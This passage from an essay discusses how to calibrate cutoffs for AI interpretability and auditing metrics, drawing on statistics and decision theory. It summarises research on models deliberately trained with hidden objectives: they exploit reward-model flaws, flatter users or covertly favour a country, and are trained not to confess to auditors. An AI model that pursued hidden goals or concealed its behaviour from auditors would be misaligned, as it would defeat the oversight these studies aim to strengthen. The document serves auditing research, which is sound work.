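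They first altered existing circuits by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of them. The circuits came from ten InterpBench networks and from other researchers' published work on four tasks in pretrained language models. Ranking by faithfulness put 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of altered circuits in the wrong order on the language-model tasks, and 0.7% to 16.3% on the InterpBench networks. They then compared circuits found by four automatic methods on the language-model tasks, and the error rate rose to between 13.2% and 24.4%.

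Those rates are for resampling, where the researcher overwrites everything outside the circuit with activity from other prompts. They sound worse than they are, because among the automatically found circuits on the language-model tasks, the wrongly preferred circuit matched the model's answers only one or two percentage points less often on average. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that the two measures can differ harmlessly, since a tiny change in probability can flip an answer that was nearly a tie.

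The errors are much more serious when the researcher sets everything outside the circuit to zero. On a task about comparing years, faithfulness scores misranked 53.4% of the pairs of altered circuits, and choosing the higher-scoring circuit in those pairs lowered accuracy by about 26 points. On one InterpBench network, the altered circuit scored higher than the true one in 71.7% of comparisons, and these higher-scoring circuits were on average 61 points worse. The InterpBench networks may exaggerate the problem, since Gupta and colleagues had already found that parts outside the circuit affect the output when set to zero. But the year-comparison task uses an ordinary pretrained model.

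Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to the overwriting. The components inside a circuit still receive signals from outside it, and a worse circuit may be less disrupted by artificial ones. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, and the correction held on new prompts. But they allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so each ranking had many chances to flip. The result is good evidence that the altered signals contribute to the misranking, but it doesn't measure how much of it they cause.

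An auditor who inherits a faithfulness threshold of 0.95 could run the same kind of check by scoring the true InterpBench circuits and damaged copies of them, then counting how many of each pass at 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. The results would apply only to the ablation she used. Circuits published for real language models are a worse reference because some are not very good. For example, one of Geng and colleagues' tasks was completing the documentation of a Python function, and the published circuit for it gave the model's answer only 34% of the time.

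### Controls that should fail

An auditor can also calibrate a metric on cases where there is nothing to find. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scans with the standard methods of the time. Some brain regions seemed to respond to the photographs because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for making thousands of comparisons.

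*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks. In its own small demonstration, a probe trained on the internal activity of a language model with random weights predicted better than chance whether a film review was positive or negative. The model had learned nothing, but its activity still contained information about the review's words in scrambled form, and the probe could learn from that. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network has computed the sentiment.

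The remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on a network that lacks the mechanism and require the real network to do clearly better. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several controls besides fully random weights: randomising one block of the network, rotating its internal activity at random, shuffling the labels, or using a partly trained checkpoint. Each control rules out a different explanation. For example, if a probe does as well on a partly trained checkpoint as on the finished model, it can't be detecting something the model learned late in training.

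These controls can take little compute. If the real network scores higher than all of *B* random ones, the p-value is 1/(*B* + 1), so 20 random networks are enough to get below 0.05. The paper rightly calls this "a low bar". Beating random networks shows only that there is something to find, and the proposed explanation of it could still be wrong.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* applies the idea to the metrics for sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder stores the direction each feature represents. The researchers trained some autoencoders normally and others with each direction kept close to a random starting point. If the standard metrics detect real features, the normal autoencoders should score much higher.

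| Metric | Normal training | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |

An interpretability cutoff of 0.85 would pass both versions, and the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is too narrow for a useful cutoff. But "near random" overstates how random the directions were, because they could move until their cosine similarity with the starting point fell to 0.8, which leaves up to 36% of a direction's squared length free to be learned. When the researchers froze the directions completely, explained variance fell to 0.58. So explained variance distinguishes a trained autoencoder from a truly random one, but hardly from one that has learned only a little.

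For circuits, the natural control is a random set with the same number of connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used ACDC to find 75 circuits for a simple copying task in five language models, and compared each circuit with 100 such random sets. Each circuit outperformed all 100 of its random sets. Removing a circuit reduced copying accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six.

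When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the search for a copying circuit with new examples of the same kind, they got a substantially different circuit. In the largest model, two such circuits shared on average only 38% of their combined connections. The circuits still seemed to do the same computation, because those found with rare words mostly worked on common words, and vice versa. So beating random sets of connections can show that a circuit is sufficient for a task without showing that it is the only one. The random sets were also a weak baseline, because their connections didn't have to form a path from input to output.

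In the same paper, a circuit's accuracy depended heavily on how it was scored. A lenient method keeps every outgoing connection of any component the circuit uses, while a strict method keeps only the connections that the search selected. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher with the lenient method, so a cutoff calibrated with one method would be meaningless with the other.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, confirmed that the rules used different components, and found that their tests detected this. Without this check, a finding of no difference might only have meant that the tests were not sensitive enough.

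### Models with planted objectives

Calibrating a detector of hidden behaviour requires faulty models, and naturally faulty ones are hard to use. The usual reason for planting faults instead, given in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), is that the ground truth for natural misalignment is often unknown. An auditor could collect faults that people have discovered in released models, but these may be easier to detect than average because somebody has already found them.

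In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams of researchers to find the hidden objective. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which failed, could only query the model and had no access to its weights or training data. The exercise showed that an audit can work, but four teams are far too few to estimate an error rate, since the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 30% to 95%. The same teams also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

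Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start each investigation afresh. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, by training models either on example conversations or on invented documents that described the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 56 models in total. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

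The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment, but only 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment. An auditor who calibrated only on the first group would expect to find more than twice as many faults in the second group as she actually would.

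AuditBench also illustrates why the fresh cases should be of a different kind. Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools on 12 of the models, all of which had the weaker concealment. On document-trained models with this weaker concealment, tools that read the model's internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger concealment, the same tools lowered it by three or four points. I suspect this difference is partly the usual result of tuning on one kind of case, although the stronger concealment is also harder to get past.

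Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the agent always has to guess. The success rates are therefore a kind of sensitivity, and they don't measure how often the agent would flag a clean model. To measure that false alarm rate, an auditor would have to add clean models and let the agent answer "nothing found". Even then, an apparent false alarm might be a real finding, since Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the original model had quirks of its own.

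### Are planted faults too easy to find?

The main objection to calibrating on planted faults is that planting them leaves detectable traces in the model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models' internal activity on the first five tokens of random web text before and after training on a narrow subject. The average difference, translated into words, often revealed the subject. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", although the web text was unrelated to baking.

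Minder and colleagues gave this information to an AI agent, which identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of 33 models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many prompts. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The researchers think the models overfit. When every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its errors through a slight, constant bias toward baking.

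A detector might therefore catch 80 of 100 models with planted faults by picking up such traces, but miss a fault that developed gradually during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues concede that their models may be easier to audit for this reason.

One reply is to plant faults more carefully. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace that narrow training leaves. With equal amounts of narrow and unrelated text, none of their agents averaged more than 2 out of 5 for describing the training. But the models also learned the planted facts less well, one of them even with a small amount of unrelated text. An auditor who uses this method has to check that the model still has the fault.

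A second reply is to accept the bias and use it. If planted faults are easier to detect than natural ones, a detector that catches 80% of planted faults will catch at most 80% of natural ones, and a detector that does badly on planted faults can be rejected outright. This reasoning works only if planted faults are always easier to detect.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) give reasons to doubt that in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. A "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour. They found that planting can damage a model so much that some tools do worse. In one published collection, the models had learned a secret rule for answering yes or no, and had partly lost the ability to hold a conversation. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them by a gentler method. The logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activity into words, tended to improve most on the models that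 recovered the most general ability. In a second collection of 19 models, the logit lens also did better on models that had stayed closer to the original (the correlation with a test of general knowledge was 0.76).

The evidence is fairly thin, since it is correlational and mainly concerns one tool. But it is enough to make the ceiling argument unreliable, because a poor result on planted faults might be due to a bad detector or to bad test models.

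Wang and colleagues propose checking five things before using a model with a planted fault: whether it shows the fault when it should, has kept its general knowledge, still converses well, writes out reasoning that resembles the original model's, and reveals the fault in its internal activity. They also suggest averaging its weights with the original model's, which weakens the fault a little but repairs much of the damage done by planting it. They advise against mixing in chat data without checking the effect. This partly conflicts with the advice of Minder and colleagues, who recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible but tested general web text, not chat.

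Until someone can calibrate on natural faults, an auditor can plant faults in several ways and report each result separately. A single average would hide the most useful information, which is how much detection varies between kinds of fault. The deception probe that Cooney and colleagues tested, for example, did far worse on planted-behaviour models than on instructed lies. If a detector catches 95% of one kind of fault and 40% of another, the auditor has no good reason to expect it to catch more than 40% of a kind she hasn't seen, and it may well catch less.

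### Setting a cutoff without known answers

Some cutoffs have no known cases to calibrate against. Nobody has a set of models that are only just able to help a novice build a weapon, or a set of circuits that people understand just well enough for a safe release. Exam boards have a similar problem. They have no independent record of which candidates deserve to pass, so they usually ask a panel of experts.

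The best-known procedure is named after William Angoff, who described it in a 1971 handbook chapter on educational measurement. Each judge imagines a candidate who is just good enough to pass and estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The sum of these estimates is the judge's pass mark, and the panel's pass mark is the average across judges. For example, a judge who gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for three questions sets a pass mark of 1.8 out of 3, or 60%. Many panels then discuss their disagreements, look at how real candidates did, and estimate again.

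The same procedure could turn a capability threshold stated in words into a score on a test. Biosecurity experts would imagine a model that only just meets the description and estimate its chance of answering each question correctly. This would at least make the judgement explicit, and the spread of the experts' estimates would show how uncertain it is. But the experts would have no experience of borderline dangerous models to draw on, whereas experienced teachers have met many borderline students. Models can also fail easy questions and answer very hard ones, so judgements based on people may not apply to them. Even with people, judges tend to underestimate how well borderline candidates do on easy questions and overestimate how well they do on hard ones.

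Gene Glass, an educational statistician, argued in *Standards and Criteria* (1978) that every method of deriving a pass mark was either openly arbitrary or rested on arbitrary premises. He pointed out that different methods gave very different pass marks for the same test, which shouldn't happen if the judges were detecting a real boundary between competence and incompetence. He preferred to ask whether performance was improving or declining, which doesn't require a boundary.

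James Popham replied in the same journal that "arbitrary" can mean either capricious or based on judgement. Pass marks are based on judgement, but so are many reasonable decisions, and a panel that follows a careful procedure need not be capricious. Ronald Hambleton and others defended pass marks on similar grounds, and pointed out that schools have to make decisions about students anyway.

Popham's distinction seems to justify using judgement, but it doesn't answer Glass's evidence that the result depends heavily on the method. An audit that relies on a panel could address this by using two methods or two panels and publishing both results. If the results are 55% and 60%, the cutoff is probably good enough to use, but 45% and 70% would give the audit only a range. Glass's alternative is less helpful for audits, because comparing a model with the previous one can't show whether either is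 too dangerous to release.

### Cutoffs simulated for each case

In *Dynamic Fit Index Cutoffs for Confirmatory Factor Analysis Models* (2023), Daniel McNeish and Melissa Wolf tried to improve on Hu and Bentler's cutoff for fit indices, which came from simulations of one type of model, with 15 questions measuring three factors.

McNeish and Wolf's method simulates a new cutoff for each researcher's own model:

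1. Assume that her model is exactly right, and generate several hundred artificial datasets from it, each as large as the real one.
2. Add a specific error, such as a link between two questions that her model leaves out, and generate several hundred more.
3. Fit her original model to all the datasets and record the fit index each time.
4. Look for a cutoff that rejects at least 95% of the wrong cases and at most 5% of the right ones. If there isn't one, try 90% and 10%.

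If the second attempt also fails, the conclusion is that no cutoff works. This is useful to know, and a rule of thumb can't show it. The hidden-behaviour detector would fail both attempts. At a cutoff of 0.3, it flags enough of the planted models but also 40% of the clean ones. At 0.5, it flags only 80% of the planted models and still flags 15% of the clean ones. No cutoff could meet even the looser requirement, so by this standard the auditor needs a better detector.

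An auditor could copy the method by planting faults in copies of the model she is auditing and using harmlessly trained copies as the sound cases. She would then not have to worry that the detector behaves differently on other models. But this would be expensive, and the developer would have to hand over the weights or do the training. She would also still have to decide how serious a fault the cutoff should catch, just as McNeish and Wolf's users have to decide how large an error to add. For example, a cutoff calibrated on copies that insert a security flaw in one program out of ten may fail to catch a model that does so in one out of ten thousand.

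## Choosing a cutoff from the costs of error

An auditor can calculate which cutoff does the least harm on average by combining the hidden-behaviour detector's error table with the base rate and the harm of each kind of error.

### Expected cost

Let *b* be the base rate, *M* the cost of a false pass and *F* the cost of a false alarm. A randomly chosen model has the fault with probability *b*, and the detector misses a share of faulty models equal to 1 − sensitivity. The model is sound with probability 1 − *b*, and the detector flags a share of sound models equal to the false alarm rate. The expected cost per audited model is therefore

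*b* × (1 − sensitivity) × *M* + (1 − *b*) × (false alarm rate) × *F*

Only the ratio of *M* to *F* affects the choice of cutoff, so the auditor can set *F* to 1 and measure both costs in false alarms instead of money. Suppose 5% of the models she audits have the fault (this figure and the costs are invented, like the detector).

| Choice | False passes per 1,000 models | False alarms per 1,000 models | Cost per model if *M* = 50 | Cost per model if *M* = 10 |
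|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff 0.3 | 2.5 | 380 | 0.505 | 0.405 |
| Cutoff 0.5 | 10 | 142.5 | 0.643 | 0.243 |
| Cutoff 0.7 | 20 | 38 | 1.038 | 0.238 |
| Flag every model | 0 | 950 | 0.950 | 0.950 |

For the same detector, the best cutoff is 0.3 if the auditor considers a false pass as bad as 50 false alarms (*M* = 50), but 0.7, narrowly, if the auditor considers it only as bad as 10. At *M* = 50, a cutoff of 0.7 is worse than flagging every model without running the detector.

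The cutoff of 0.7 is only slightly better than 0.5, and the difference doesn't mean much. If 10 of the 100 clean models had scored between 0.5 and 0.7 instead of 11, 0.5 would have been the better cutoff.

The auditor can reach the same answers by considering one model at a time. Suppose she thinks a particular model has the fault with probability *p*. Passing it has an expected cost of *pM*, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Flagging is cheaper when

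*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

This comes to about 2% when *M* is 50 and 9% when *M* is 10. So an auditor who cares a lot about false passes should flag many models that are probably sound.

To get from a score to a probability, she needs the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the score is among faulty models than among sound ones. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that the model is faulty as the likelihood ratio times *b*/(1 − *b*). She should therefore flag a model when

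likelihood ratio > (1 − *b*)*F*/(*bM*)

With a base rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 0.38 when *M* is 50 and 1.9 when *M* is 10.

| Score | Planted models (of 100) | Clean models (of 100) | Likelihood ratio | Chance of fault at a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 5 | 60 | 0.08 | 0.4% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 0.60 | 3.1% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 11 | 1.82 | 8.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 60 | 4 | 15 | 44% |

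When *M* is 50, every band above 0.3 clears the bar of 0.38. When *M* is 10, the band from 0.5 to 0.7 just misses the bar of 1.9, so the auditor should flag only the models above 0.7.

The derivation assumes that correct verdicts have no cost. If dealing with a faulty model she has caught also costs something, she should subtract that from *M*. The derivation also gives a single cutoff only if higher scores always mean higher likelihood ratios. If some faulty models hid their faults so well that they scored unusually low, the best rule might flag both very high and very low scores.

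### From the courtroom to the clinic

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, doubted that a probability calculation could show whether any one hypothesis was true. They looked instead for a "rule of behaviour" that would not be wrong too often in the long run. They compared the problem to Laplace's question of how many judges' votes a court should require to convict. Whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one depends on the punishment, the danger from released criminals and the ethical views of the time. Mathematics could show how to control the two risks, but the balance between them "must be left to the investigator".

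In their method, the investigator fixes one error rate and chooses the test that minimizes the other. When both hypotheses are fully specified, that test compares the likelihood ratio with a constant. The auditor's rule has the same form, but here the constant comes from the chosen error rate instead of *b*, *M* and *F*. So an auditor who fixes a 5% false alarm rate still accepts some exchange rate between the two errors, without having to state it.

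Neyman and Pearson left the costs out because, as they had written in *On the Use and Interpretation of Certain Test Criteria* (1928), an investigator's full reasons for accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "can very rarely be expressed in numerical terms". They also gave base rates little attention in the main 1933 paper, but took them up in a sequel, *The testing of statistical hypotheses in relation to probabilities a priori*.

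The mathematician Abraham Wald developed a decision theory that assigns a numerical loss to every combination of a decision and a true state of affairs, so that statisticians can compare rules by their expected loss. Birnbaum (1977) describes it as the most systematic mathematical development of Neyman and Pearson's theory, but reports that its bearing on ordinary scientific research had remained "obscure or doubtful". That doubt has much less force for audits, because an auditor has to make a decision right away, while a scientist interpreting data need not.

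In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived two thresholds for a doctor deciding whether to test or treat a patient. If the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, the doctor should do neither. If it is above the upper threshold, she should treat without testing, because no likely result would change her mind. The test is worth doing only if the probability is between the two. The thresholds depend on how reliable and risky the test is, and on the benefits and risks of the treatment.

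The hidden-behaviour detector has a similar pair of thresholds. With *M* = 50, and ignoring the cost of running it, the detector is useful only for base rates between about 0.13% and 19%. The auditor does better to pass every model below that range and to flag every model above it. If running the detector costs something, the range is narrower.

People often find it hard to say how many times worse one error is than another. In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin instead calculate this ratio from the probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. The odds at 20% are one to four, so he must think a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

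An auditor could similarly ask the people who will rely on her verdict how likely a fault would have to be before they would want to delay a release. If they answer 2%, they consider one false pass as bad as 49 false alarms.

The next step is to calculate the net benefit of testing. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the formula as

net benefit = sensitivity × *b* − (false alarm rate) × (1 − *b*) × *w*

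where *w* is the odds at the threshold probability, or *F*/*M* in the notation used here. This ranks cutoffs in the same order as expected cost. With *M* = 50, the detector has a net benefit of 0.040 at a cutoff of 0.3 and 0.029 at 0.7, while flagging every model has a net benefit of 0.031.

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities. Vickers and colleagues drew one for 740 men with raised levels of a blood marker, 192 of whom had prostate cancer. Using a statistical model to choose whom to biopsy had a higher net benefit than biopsying everyone at thresholds from about 10%, and a higher net benefit than biopsying no one at thresholds up to about 90%. They judged that most men's thresholds would lie between 10% and 40%. The model was the best option across that range, so choosing it didn't require agreement on a single threshold.

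The curve can make a model look better than it is if researchers draw it from the same cases they used to build the model. Vickers and colleagues point out that a model built from 20 columns of random numbers for 500 patients, a tenth of whom have the disease, will typically reach an area under the ROC curve of about 0.70.

### Approving drugs

Drug regulators face the same choice with far more at stake. The usual significance level in US drug trials allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. Approval is a pass, so this level limits false passes, whereas for the detector it would limit false alarms.

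Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the significance level that would minimise expected harm to patients. It was 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few good treatments, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. If their estimates of harm are right, the usual 2.5% is much too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer.

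An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, shows where the costs came from. The cost of rejecting a good drug depends on the severity of the disease:

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people with the disease)

The years lived with disability give more weight to a year of severe illness than to a year of mild illness. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. For the harm done by a useless drug, they applied the same formula to the adverse effects of medical treatment in general and got 0.07. So rejecting a good drug is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one for pancreatic cancer, but slightly less bad for prostate cancer.

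They also ran the calculation backwards and found that a trial with a 2.5% significance level and a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works would be the best design for a disease with a severity of 0.02 that affects about 17,500 people. All 25 of the leading causes of death they examined are more severe than that. An auditor can do the same with a cutoff she has inherited. At a base rate of 5%, a cutoff of 0.7 is best for the detector only if a false pass is between about 1.3 and 10.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If she thinks a false pass is much worse than that, she has good reason to reject the cutoff, even if she doesn't know who chose it or why.

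The drug results depend a lot on simplifications. Montazerhodjat and Lo used the same 0.07 for every drug, although some cancer drugs are far more toxic than most medicines. They assumed that a drug either works by a fixed amount or doesn't work at all. They left out financial costs and the possibility that companies would develop worse drugs if approval were easier. They also gave each drug a 50% chance of working before the trial. Raising this to 60% nearly doubles the error rate that patients should accept for pancreatic cancer drugs, from 27.9% to 51.2%.

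### One in a billion flight hours

An auditor can also start from a limit on total risk and work back to a cutoff. This is how aviation got its target of one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would cause a catastrophe. An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, traces the number to British officials who were certifying Concorde in the 1960s:

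1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
2. Roughly a tenth of them were due to the aircraft's systems, which gave a limit of one in 10 million hours for all such failures together.
3. Checking that the total for a whole aircraft stayed under this limit was impractical, so the officials assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share. A hundredth of one in 10 million is one in a billion.

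Every input is a round number, and the third is an acknowledged assumption. If an aircraft had 1,000 possible catastrophic failures that each just met the limit, together they would cause one accident per million hours, the same rate the officials had counted from all causes. The UK's military airworthiness rules in *Regulatory Article 1230* still use the figures of one in 10 million hours and about 100 failures for large commercial aircraft.

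Even so, the target is a better model for AI than most cutoffs, because an engineer who disagrees with it can see which step to dispute. The limit also depends on the harm. The guidance allows about one failure in 10 million hours if it might kill a few people, and one in 100,000 if it might injure some. The FAA doesn't rely on the number alone. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable, and meeting the target isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA has kept the values because aircraft built under the whole system have proved acceptably safe in service, which is much stronger evidence than the original derivation.

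AI developers don't have a comparable record for the first step, since attacks like those behind Anthropic's uplift threshold of 2.8 are very rare.

A risk target for the detector might be at most 5 false passes per 1,000 audited models, which only the cutoff of 0.3 meets. Such a target is simple to state and doesn't require anyone to estimate how much harm a false pass does, but it doesn't account for the 380 false alarms. An auditor who uses one should at least check that somebody is willing to accept the false alarms.

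### Disputed costs and base rates

Nobody knows what share of AI models have a hidden fault, and reasonable people will disagree about how bad it would be to miss one. This is a serious difficulty, but the auditor often needs only a range. With a base rate of 5%, the detector's best cutoff changes at just a few points:

| A false pass is as bad as | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1.3 false alarms | Pass every model |
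| 1.3 to 10.5 false alarms | Cutoff 0.7 |
| 10.5 to 32 false alarms | Cutoff 0.5 |
| 32 to 228 false alarms | Cutoff 0.3 |
| More than 228 false alarms | Flag every model |

Someone who puts the ratio at 40 should choose the same cutoff as someone who puts it at 200. A wide range of base rates can also lead to the same choice. If a false pass is as bad as 50 false alarms, 0.3 is the best of the three cutoffs for any base rate from about 3.2% to 19%. When the base rate is low, halving it has nearly the same effect as halving *M*, because the rule multiplies the two.

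A base rate can rest on evidence as well as opinion. *considering some anti bayesian arguments in the context of fda draft guidance* (2026), a blog post about the use of prior probabilities in drug trials, approves of the regulator's description of a prior as information from before the study. For the auditor, that information might include how often earlier audits of similar models found the fault, though she would have to allow for the faults those audits missed.

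If the range covers more than one cutoff, she can look for one that is never much worse than the best choice. Suppose one group of experts puts the cost ratio at 10 and another at 50. At a base rate of 5%, a cutoff of 0.5 raises the cost per model by at most 0.14 over the best choice, whichever group is right. The maximum increase is 0.17 for a cutoff of 0.3 and 0.53 for a cutoff of 0.7. So 0.5 is a sensible compromise, although neither group would have picked it.

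Wald studied a more cautious rule, minimax, which needs no base rate. It chooses the option whose worst expected cost is lowest. With *M* = 10, a cutoff of 0.3 has an expected cost of 0.5 if the model is faulty and 0.4 if it is sound, so its worst case is 0.5. The worst cases for cutoffs of 0.5 and 0.7 are 2 and 4, both for faulty models. Minimax therefore selects 0.3, the cutoff that would be best if at least 14% of models were faulty.

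That may be far too pessimistic. With *M* = 50, the minimax choice is to flag every model, which makes the detector useless. Minimax becomes more reasonable when the auditor can rule out some base rates, as she usually can. If she is confident that the base rate is between 1% and 10%, and *M* is 10, the lowest worst-case cost is 0.335, at a cutoff of 0.5.

Ranges are less helpful when a false pass could lead to a catastrophe, because the best cutoff then depends on a probability too small for anyone to measure well. Suppose an ordinary false pass is as bad as 20 false alarms, but one in 10,000 leads to a disaster as bad as 10 million false alarms. The possible disaster raises *M* from 20 to 1,020, and at a base rate of 5% the auditor should flag every model. If the chance of disaster is instead one in a million, *M* is only 30 and the best cutoff is 0.5.

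One reply is that *F* depends on what happens to a flagged model. If a flag leads to a ban, flagging every model would be absurd, but if it leads to a week of closer inspection, it may be reasonable to inspect every model that could cause a catastrophe. The detector would then be the wrong tool for deciding whether to inspect a model, but the auditor could use it to decide which models to inspect first.

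Another reply is to set a hard limit on the risk of catastrophe and compare costs only among the options that meet it. Expected cost makes most sense when losses average out over many decisions, and an unrecoverable disaster never averages out. But checking whether an option meets the limit still requires an estimate of the same tiny probability, so the limit makes the auditor's values clearer without improving her evidence.

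People with an interest in the verdict may also try to influence how much weight each kind of error gets. A false alarm mostly hurts the developer, by delaying its launch, while much of the harm from a false pass may fall on other people. Suppose a false pass is as bad as 50 false alarms for society, but the developer would bear only a fifth of that harm. For the developer, a false pass is then only as bad as 10 false alarms, so even a sincere developer will prefer a cutoff of 0.7 when 0.3 would be best for society.

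Publishing *b*, *M* and *F* with the cutoff lets others substitute their own values and see whether the verdict changes, whereas leaving the costs unstated would only hide the problem. It also helps to separate the people who estimate the costs from those who decide. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patient representatives, perhaps joined by doctors, drug companies and others, could estimate the costs of the two errors. The board would only give advice, partly so that no one party could exploit the process.

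### Risk thresholds for advanced AI

AI developers' safety frameworks seldom contain enough numbers for this calculation. OpenAI's framework defines a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the framework only 10% for stating its risk tolerance in numbers, because the framework doesn't attach probabilities to such harms. It therefore provides a rough value for the harm in *M*, but no limit on the acceptable risk of that harm.

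Other papers describe similar gaps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" identifies a real concern about biological weapons but is too imprecise to enforce consistently. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds no widely agreed criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable. It proposes building testable thresholds with Bayesian networks, which connect uncertain quantities through conditional probabilities.

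The most detailed attempt to fill these gaps is by Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They calculate the harm from each kind of attack as

expected harm = (attacks per year) × (chance that an attack succeeds) × (harm per successful attack)

They do this with and without AI and add up the differences. They then multiply the total by a factor for how the developer releases the model, because a model anyone can use does more harm than one only vetted customers can use.

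For cyberattacks, the calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year. Under its assumptions, public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. The calculation compares this with $1 billion, a figure from California's law on catastrophic AI risk. To keep the added damage below $1 billion, safeguards would have to reduce effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows.

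These figures are very uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for the $500 billion runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and Anterola and colleagues chose many of the other inputs themselves. The comparison is also inexact, because California's $1 billion refers to a single incident, while the $68 billion is a yearly total mostly from small crimes. The model also leaves out how AI helps defenders.

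Still, the verdict on public access depends much less on the assumptions than the dollar figure does. With the lowest estimate of cybercrime, the added harm is about $14 billion. If defenders cancelled out the effect of AI on phishing and other common crimes, about $18 billion would remain under the central estimate. The verdict on access for vetted customers does depend on the assumptions, and Anterola and colleagues say that it would need independent audits of the safeguards. The ranges are useful here because they show which verdict holds despite the uncertainty.

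The lowest cutoff they propose doesn't depend on the harm calculation. They would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network at all, using up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, while no model from before 2026 had succeeded. They argue that a change from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding is harder to dispute than a cutoff at a success rate such as 5%. This is probably true, but the cutoff therefore marks a change in ability, not a level of harm that anyone has judged unacceptable.

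The cutoff also has a statistical flaw. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that a single lucky attempt won't trigger the cutoff. But with the type of interval they use, one success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25%, which would still trigger it. Errors in the other direction are also common, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts. Whether ten attempts are enough, and whether one success should count, depends on the costs of the two errors, so choosing the cutoff still requires the calculation it was meant to avoid.

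Anterola and colleagues propose no numeric threshold for biological weapons, and give no values for the number of attacks or the casualties, because the evidence is too thin to support a threshold. They break an attack into stages and multiply the chances of success at each one. But existing tests mostly measure whether a model can supply information, and the field has no agreed tests for some of the later stages, which depend more on practical skill. They also warn that multiplying can understate the risk if an attacker has several routes through a stage. For example, two independent routes that each work 10% of the time give a 19% chance of getting through.

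## What a pass does and does not show

Even the cutoff that does the least harm on average lets some faulty models pass, so a pass can't show that a model is sound. People who think it does usually make one of four mistakes: they forget how common the fault was before the test, rely on too few trials, assume that an undetected fault is absent, or expect the model to behave in use as it did in the test.

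### The chance of a fault after a pass

At a cutoff of 0.5, the hidden-behaviour detector misses 20% of faulty models and passes 85% of sound ones, according to the invented error table. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a passed model has the fault is

0.20*b* / (0.20*b* + 0.85(1 − *b*))

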